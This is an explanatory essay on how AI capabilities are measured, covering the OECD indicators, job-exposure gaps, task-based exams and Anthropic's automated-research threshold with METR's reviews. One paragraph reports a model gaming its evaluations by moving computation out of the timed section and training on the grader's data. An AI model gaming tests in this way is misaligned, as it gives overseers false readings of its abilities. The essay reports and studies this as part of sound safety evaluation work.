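The OECD's AI Capability Indicators start from abilities, which the OECD prefers because there are thousands of work tasks and most of them need several abilities at once. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters behind the nine scales. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Domain | Level (1 to 5) | What kept AI from the next level |
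|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited perception of social situations |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems put in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | No intentions or assessment of its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Poor at evaluating its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning from interaction with the world |
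| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, work with people |

All the ratings are 2 or 3 because of how the OECD built the scales. It put what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what it had not yet achieved at the top, with full human ability at level 5. A rating of 3 therefore doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to full human ability.

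The OECD gives keyword search as a typical task at level 1 of its Language scale. A system at this level follows rules that people wrote, so it could find every e-mail containing the word "refund" but would miss one that said only "I want my money back."

At level 2, a system produces grammatical sentences, draws on a single body of text and can do basic analysis. The OECD puts Apple's assistant Siri at the low end of this level. In an office, such a system might read an e-mail aloud and send a simple reply.

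A level 3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings, and shows some logic and social reasoning. Its typical tasks are scoring essays and sorting texts into categories. The OECD judged that the best language models of 2024 only just reached this level.

Level 4 requires a system to interpret context properly and use web-scale knowledge. It must also handle speech and images as well as text, cope with languages with little written material, and keep learning without a major redesign. A level 5 system recognises style, tone and humour, thinks critically about live events, learns any language from a small sample, and learns continuously.

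An office that wants its e-mails summarised needs the first part of level 4, because a summary can go wrong if the system misses the context. The office has no use for rare languages. The scale's six dimensions needn't improve together, so a system may be excellent at what a job needs and still get a low rating because it is weak at something else.

The OECD gives two different rules for such mixtures. Its overview requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level reliably, while its chapter on method requires the system to simulate "all aspects". In 2024 the experts thought language models lacked sound reasoning and couldn't learn as they went. The models still reached level 3 under the looser rule, but would presumably have been at level 2 under the stricter one.

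### Rating AI without a benchmark

For language, the authors could draw on thousands of tests. They looked at one or more major benchmarks for about half of the field's 40 or so types of task, and matched performance on these benchmarks to the levels. Even here, the match can change because researchers make their shared tests harder as AI improves.

Social interaction has few such benchmarks, so the authors judged well-known systems on seven dimensions, including social memory, identity and whether the system has a body. They put ChatGPT running GPT-4o at level 2, because it remembers conversations well but has no body or sense of identity. Sony's robot AIBO, also at level 2, has a body and a basic identity but is much worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems. The two systems have nearly opposite strengths, which the level alone doesn't show.

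Ratings can also combine systems that nobody could use together. Two of the OECD's ratings depend on programs that a company doesn't get when it buys a chatbot. The OECD gave AI a 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in games, but considered language models typical of level 2. It gave AI a 2 for problem solving because of old-fashioned logical programs, while its announcement of the indicators put language models at level 1.

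Levels on different scales aren't necessarily equally hard to reach. Language models sometimes invent facts, and the experts had to decide at what level AI would stop doing so. On the Knowledge scale, that is level 5. The Language scale also puts critical thinking at level 5, but the Metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and may harmonise the scales later.

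The overview gives a single level for each domain, with no range to show how far the experts disagreed. Two people wrote the Problem solving scale, two wrote the Creativity scale and 14 wrote the Social interaction scale. Reviewers checked their work, but the OECD's earlier numeracy ratings had shown that a panel can split almost evenly, and the overview would report an eight-to-seven vote on a level the same way as a unanimous one.

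### Still rating the AI of 2024

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned to start a panel of experts that year, modelled on a University of Chicago survey of economists. The panel would answer monthly questions about abilities that no public benchmark tests.

In early 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and listed updating them as a priority for the year. By June, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new exposure measure but no second edition of the ratings and no survey results. The new tests the OECD plans are further off than either.

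AI's ratings on some of these scales can change within two years. In problem solving, level 3 includes word problems like those on standard school and university tests. The experts thought that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was too unreliable for that level. In July 2025, the month after the OECD published the ratings, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Level 3 also covers social and ethical reasoning, so mathematics alone wouldn't decide the rating, but the mathematical part would now rate above level 2.

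The delay comes partly from the method. Running a new language model through a benchmark takes a few hours, but the OECD has to collect results in nine domains, agree on what they mean and consult its network of researchers. The monthly panel would help reduce the delay, if its members have used the latest systems.

### From levels to a gap

In May 2026 the OECD published its exposure measure, which compares AI's capability levels with the levels that about 900 occupations require. The result is an AI Capability Gap index, in which a smaller gap means higher exposure.

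The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out a plan in 2025 for comparing AI's capabilities with those that jobs require. People who know a sample of jobs would judge the level each job requires in each domain. AI techniques and statistics would extend those judgements to other occupations and tasks, and the OECD would then subtract AI's levels from the required ones.

The chapter includes a tentative example, a teacher adapting lessons to pupils with different needs. The simplest way to calculate the gap is to add up the levels AI is short of:

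| Domain | Level the task needs | AI in November 2024 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A job that needs no more than AI's current level in any domain would have a gap of zero. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reports that billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero in the OECD's results. These are the gaps it gives for groups of occupations:

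| Occupation group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Education's gap of 5.8 is smaller than the 7 for the single teaching task, even though it should cover all nine domains. The group includes less demanding jobs, and the OECD may have revised its ratings or calculated the gap differently. The figure depends heavily on someone's judgement of what level a teacher needs, which is no easier to test than the level AI has reached.

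Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* stresses that the OECD doesn't intend the gap as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what people want. A gap of zero also doesn't show that AI does the job well, because the OECD's levels describe abilities and the OECD didn't test chatbots on actual work, such as a month of a billing clerk's tasks.

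The results depend on how recent the ratings are. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and science. The only ratings the OECD had published were from November 2024. If AI has gained that level since, the measure already understates how exposed programmers and financial analysts are.

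### Lawyers and cooks

The OECD's gap and Mouchel and colleagues' exposure scores lead to almost opposite conclusions about some workers. The OECD places lawyers and judges among the occupations furthest from AI's capabilities, and food preparation much closer. In Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated scores, legal work has an exposure of 0.60, higher than in GPT-4's ratings, while the lowest-paid fifth of workers average 0.09.

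Both can be right because the OECD's gap measures whether AI has every ability a job requires, while the exposure score measures how much of the working day AI could speed up. A lawyer might have AI draft contracts in half the time, but the rest of the case might still need judgement that AI lacks.

Adding up levels can also mislead, because the total doesn't show whether a gap in one domain prevents AI from doing the job. Suppose AI matches a cook in every domain except manipulation, where it is two levels short, and is one level short of a lawyer in six domains. The total gap is 2 for the cook and 6 for the lawyer. But a robot that can't handle food can't make dinner, while AI may still do hours of useful legal work every week. The OECD's 2022 survey of job tasks had the same problem when it counted every capability equally.

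An official choosing whether to retrain kitchen staff or paralegals would learn more from the separate shortfalls than from the total. The OECD's measure does at least distinguish jobs exposed mainly to language systems from those exposed mainly to robots, which is useful because a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker may have similar totals but need different courses.

### Asking workers about the work

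Every measure that uses O*NET also depends on its list of tasks, so work that isn't on the list doesn't affect the result. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that checked the list for six occupations. An automated system interviewed 132 workers about what they do, and the researchers combined the workers' 2,726 task reports into 202 statements. Another 318 people in the same occupations rated how relevant and important the statements were.

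Of the 202 statements, 79 (nearly two-fifths) had no counterpart in O*NET, and another 58 made an existing description more precise. The gap is smaller when the researchers count how often workers mention each task. They set aside some workers' reports and found that O*NET covered 79% of the tasks in them, compared with 89% for TaskNet. So the tasks missing from O*NET are probably less common than the listed ones, and an average of 22 interviews per occupation still doesn't find every task.

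Replacing O*NET's list with TaskNet's raised some estimates of exposure to AI and lowered others. A fuller list therefore doesn't always make AI look less capable, even though the benchmarks mostly leave out work with colleagues. AI must be able to help with some of the work that O*NET leaves out.

People with the same job title also do different tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI* (2025) criticises most exposure measures for assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. It combines a language model's ratings with British workers' reports of which tasks matter in their jobs.

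In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) give workers a larger role. They argue that experts are poor at predicting what an AI system will do but good at describing what their own work requires, and that a job's requirements change far more slowly than AI does. So they asked 410 employees in six fields how important each of 18 mental capabilities, such as working memory, is for their work. They also tested how much of each capability six AI systems have.

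The tests are existing benchmarks in which a language model has rated how much of each capability every question demands. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. If an athlete has cleared 85% of her jumps, we can't predict the next one without knowing how high the bar was. But if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. The technique comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which found that these profiles of what questions demand predicted a model's success on unfamiliar tasks better than other methods did.

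This division of labour avoids much of the problem with the OECD's surveys, in which computer scientists had to guess what a metalworker does. When a new model appears, researchers can rerun the tests and keep the employees' answers. But the employees said only how important a capability is, not how much of it the job requires. If social understanding is essential to a job and a system is fairly good at it, the method gives a high score even if the job needs someone exceptional. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to choose which tasks to try AI on, and then running a trial.

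### Exams written by a language model

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler tried to replace judgement about AI with tests of real job tasks that they could afford to repeat often. They took 2,058 core O*NET tasks from 123 occupations in business, computing and management, and had a language model write a practical exam for each suitable task.

For a tax preparer, for instance, the model writes an exam on the task of working out taxes owed and completing the forms. It writes an overview first, then instructions, records for an imaginary client, rules for submitting answers, an answer key and a program that scores the answers. The AI system taking the exam receives only the instructions, records and rules.

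Only 149 of the tasks, or 7%, were suitable, because the exam had to work in plain text without any tools. Most of the others need things like images, spreadsheets or web searches, which AI agents now use routinely. The text-only format is a limit of this first version, so the other 93% of tasks aren't necessarily beyond AI or too hard to test.

Of the 13 systems tested on the exams, the leading ones had median scores of 65% to 79%. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those released in 2025 averaged 66%. The systems did worst at manipulating data and financial calculations.

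These scores depend on how good the exams are. The researchers discarded any exam whose answer key scored below 99% on the scoring program. This removes exams where the program and the key clearly don't match, but the same model wrote both. If that model got a tax rule wrong, both could contain the same error, and a better model would lose marks for a correct answer. Having a few accountants check a sample of the tax exams would be an inexpensive use of expert judgement, and would show how much of the missing 21% to 35% comes from the models' mistakes rather than faulty exams.

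How Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler chose tasks may matter more than the scores. Benchmark builders usually look for tasks that are hard for AI. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler started from a list of what people do for a living and tested whatever fitted the format, easy or not. As models improve, every model will pass some of these exams, but they will still be worth running for anyone who wants to know which jobs AI can already do.

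## Safety decisions when models pass the available tests

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have each published rules for handling models that might be dangerous. Such rules usually include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or closer monitoring of how people use the model. The company has to decide whether each new model has reached a threshold, often before anyone outside the company has tried it.

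In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. One threshold was whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. The worry is that AI that does AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it.

Testing a model on a year of a researcher's job would be hard, so Anthropic used short research tasks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document that the company publishes with a new model, lists tasks that include training a language model, forecasting a time series and controlling a four-legged robot. A model that can't do these tasks can't do the whole job, but one that can might still be hopeless at choosing a research question, or at noticing after a week that an experiment was pointless.

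Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is above the threshold. A model above the threshold would pass the test 95% of the time, but a model below it would still pass 80% of the time because the test covers only the easier parts of the job. If the new model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops to about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 12%. So a failure is quite reassuring, provided the model had suitable tools and enough time, but a pass barely changes the company's estimate.

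Elliott expects tests to run out once AI has mastered a task. Anthropic ran out of tests earlier, when its models had mastered the test tasks but perhaps not the job itself, so its experts had to judge whether the models could do the job.

### Asking the staff

As the research tests became less informative, Anthropic relied more on surveys of its own technical staff. The table gives the survey results for three models. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

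| Model | Staff | Question | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | Can it completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher? | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding and tools? | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Could it already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer? | 1 |
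| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Does it have a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding? | 4 |

The seven people who judged Sonnet 4.5 each spent more than two hours trying it on their own research tasks and kept notes. One estimated that it doubled their productivity and said they now mainly managed several AI agents. These answers are better informed than the OECD's ratings of metalwork because the staff knew both the job and the system, but they still had to guess how a few hours of work would extend to a whole job.

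In the *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of its automated research tests and that the company's decision rested mainly on the survey. The tests still ranked models clearly, though. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Opus 4.5 made a language model's training 17 times as fast on average, Opus 4.6 34 times and Mythos Preview 52 times. But Anthropic couldn't use any of these scores to show that a model was below the threshold.

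Some of the scores also needed checking. In one test, Mythos Preview moved all the computation outside the timed part of the program, which made the program seem very fast. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts.

Anthropic also had to decide how to combine the staff's answers into one result. According to the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*, it checked whether most of the staff surveyed thought that the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job, and whether most put their own speed-up below threefold. The median speed-up was twofold but the mean was above threefold, so using the mean would have put the model over the threshold. A majority rule is also an odd choice for a warning system, because if eight of 18 engineers thought that a model could replace a junior colleague, that would be alarming, but the rule would count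 it as a no.

### METR's objections to the survey

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research at "very low". METR reviewed this section with access to some unpublished material and concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

METR objected to the small sample in Anthropic's survey, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys, and in its trial with programmers, people had misjudged even their own speed. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other evidence that would reveal faster progress sooner.

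If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to about 17% of all employees might still say yes, at 95% confidence. For the seven who judged Sonnet 4.5, the limit is about 35%. A bigger survey would narrow this range but wouldn't correct any mistake the staff share.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR's more serious criticism was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI might speed up research a great deal while people still did part of the work, and a survey about replacing a junior researcher wouldn't detect that speedup.

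### From one job to the pace of progress

Anthropic's new policy, published the same February (Anthropic, 2026), dealt with this by setting a threshold for the speed of AI progress. Readers found the first wording ambiguous, so version 3.1 clarified that the doubling in the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company can meet the current threshold in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two. The second also requires that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

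Testing a model can't show whether the second condition is met, because the condition concerns the whole company. To assess it, someone has to choose a measure of progress and estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Webull reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its models had begun to saturate its most concrete tests. The company still rated the risk as low.

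METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible, in the private report, that the company was above two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

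Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader of the public version would probably have imagined something like 1.3 or 1.5, and couldn't have known how close the company was to its own limit. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

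### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published a broader study on 5 November 2026. From mid-August to late October, it had examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, staffing data and employee surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

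The published part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices affect the estimate more. The estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

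The assumption about difficulty matters because a combined score has no natural unit. If three successive models score 140, 150 and 160, whether the two 10-point gains are equal depends on how many tasks of each difficulty lie between the models, which nobody can observe directly. A claim that progress has doubled compares the sizes of such gains, so it requires much stronger assumptions about the scale than a claim that one model is better than another.

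METR therefore also used other evidence, and said it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The acceleration might also be limited to work that a program or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR might have overstated the change if Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its records suggest.

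Finding the cause of the acceleration took even more judgement. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no common view.

The policy compares Anthropic's progress both with the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without much help from AI and with the pace it would expect now without such help. On METR's central figures, the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. This meets the first comparison's test of a doubling but not the second's, because Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and its actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. METR's estimates are too rough to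 settle the matter.

In informal Slack polls, staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A large personal speed-up is also compatible with a much smaller effect on the company. Suppose 55% of the time needed to develop a model is work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest is waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. Development then takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half, of the original time. Even if AI made the first part instantaneous, development would be only 2.2 times as fast.

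### What readers could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers when a finding depended on something they couldn't see. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

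Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would work against a policy meant to control its risks. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

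The unreleased models noticeably changed the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Scores for newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, as outside researchers usually have to, so their results describe systems that the laboratory may already have replaced.

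People who read the same report also drew different conclusions about the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had not expected others to be surprised, because a system card six weeks earlier had given an estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

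### A threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It had filed to sell shares to the public, and it made the statement in an amendment to its prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to buyers. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

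In earlier versions of the prospectus, the company warned on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added on 2 November that this had already happened to it. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, still said that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

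There is a good case for acting on expected progress. Benchmarks can show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend may add safeguards a generation of models too late. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, which also favours acting early.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the decision. METR could examine past acceleration in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic's forecasts for future models were redacted. The prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration the company expects, or when. If those models turn out to be ordinary, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or just early.

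What the company does at the threshold also matters. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models behave as intended, and wants its own search for weaknesses in its safeguards to do better than outsiders do through its reward programmes. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Critics can fairly ask what a threshold is worth if the strictest measures depend on competitors. A company might reply that stopping alone would leave the lead to someone less careful.

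On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause doesn't stop the company from using new models for its own research, which is the activity this threshold concerns.

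### Staff, outsiders and a list of tasks

Anthropic's employees have worked with the unreleased models and know which experiments still need a person. They also have a stake in the answer, although it is hard to say which way that biases them. Answering yes can lead to costly safeguards and delays, but it also signals to investors that the company's models are remarkably capable, and the company's lawyers have a reason to mention every risk in a prospectus. Someone who assumes that staff always understate or always exaggerate what AI can do could easily correct their answers in the wrong direction.

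METR is more independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. But it needed Anthropic's permission to see the data, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. An evaluator that wants future access may soften its criticism, though METR's criticism of the August report shows no sign of this.

Outsiders without special access have to rely on what the company publishes. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Several standard economic models all implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that each line of code is as useful as before and that the code is no more verbose, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Others at METR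 disagree with the conclusion. Even if the estimate is right, Anthropic's rate of progress might not have doubled, because the estimate is of researchers' output.

Narrower questions would help all three groups. Epoch AI has proposed a list of AI research tasks that would make such judgements more specific. A survey could ask who now writes the code for an experiment, who checks the results for errors and who decides what to try next, instead of asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. With a task list, staff could record when AI took over implementing experiments and how often they still have to correct its work.

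An evaluator could then check a sample of the answers against the company's records, but couldn't check someone's feeling of being 12 times as fast. The company might also be able to publish the answers without revealing how it trains its models. A list of tasks wouldn't show how much AI speeds up the work overall, because AI could take over nine tasks out of ten and barely change the pace if everybody still has to wait for the tenth.

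### From benchmark scores to estimates of risk

Even a reliable measure of what a model can do doesn't tell a company how much harm to expect from it. A 2025 study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried to connect the two by asking experts what scores on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, would mean for the probabilities in a model of cyber risk. A follow-up, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a fuller procedure, which works roughly like this:

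1. The researchers break a harmful scenario into quantities that experts can estimate, such as the number of attempts in a year and the share that succeed.
2. They choose benchmark tasks at five levels of difficulty to stand for five levels of AI ability.
3. Each expert estimates alone how every quantity would change if attackers had AI of that level, giving a best guess and a range.
4. The experts discuss their estimates and then make new ones, which the researchers combine.

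Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed without AI. If experts think a certain level of AI would raise this to 3%, that means ten more successful attacks a year. If their estimates range from 2% to 6%, the increase is between 0 and 40. A company could compare that range with the harm it is willing to risk, and a critic who disagreed could say which number was wrong. A survey in which 16 people answered no doesn't provide numbers they could use in this way.

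The procedure is a lot of work for the experts. For a risk model with 20 quantities and five levels of ability, each expert has to make 100 estimates, twice, so the researchers let them answer in their own time over a longer period. Errors also multiply when quantities are combined. If a risk estimate is the product of four quantities and each is twice too high, the result is 16 times too high. Serious attacks are rare and victims often don't report them, so it may take years to find out whether the estimates were accurate.

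The 2025 study was a preliminary demonstration, and its researchers recommended more participants and longer discussion. They thought their results could provide rough estimates for future models based on those models' Cybench scores. But AI was already solving most of Cybench by the end of that year. Any model that solves the hardest task on the list gets the same estimate, however much more it can do, so the experts would have to start again with a harder benchmark.
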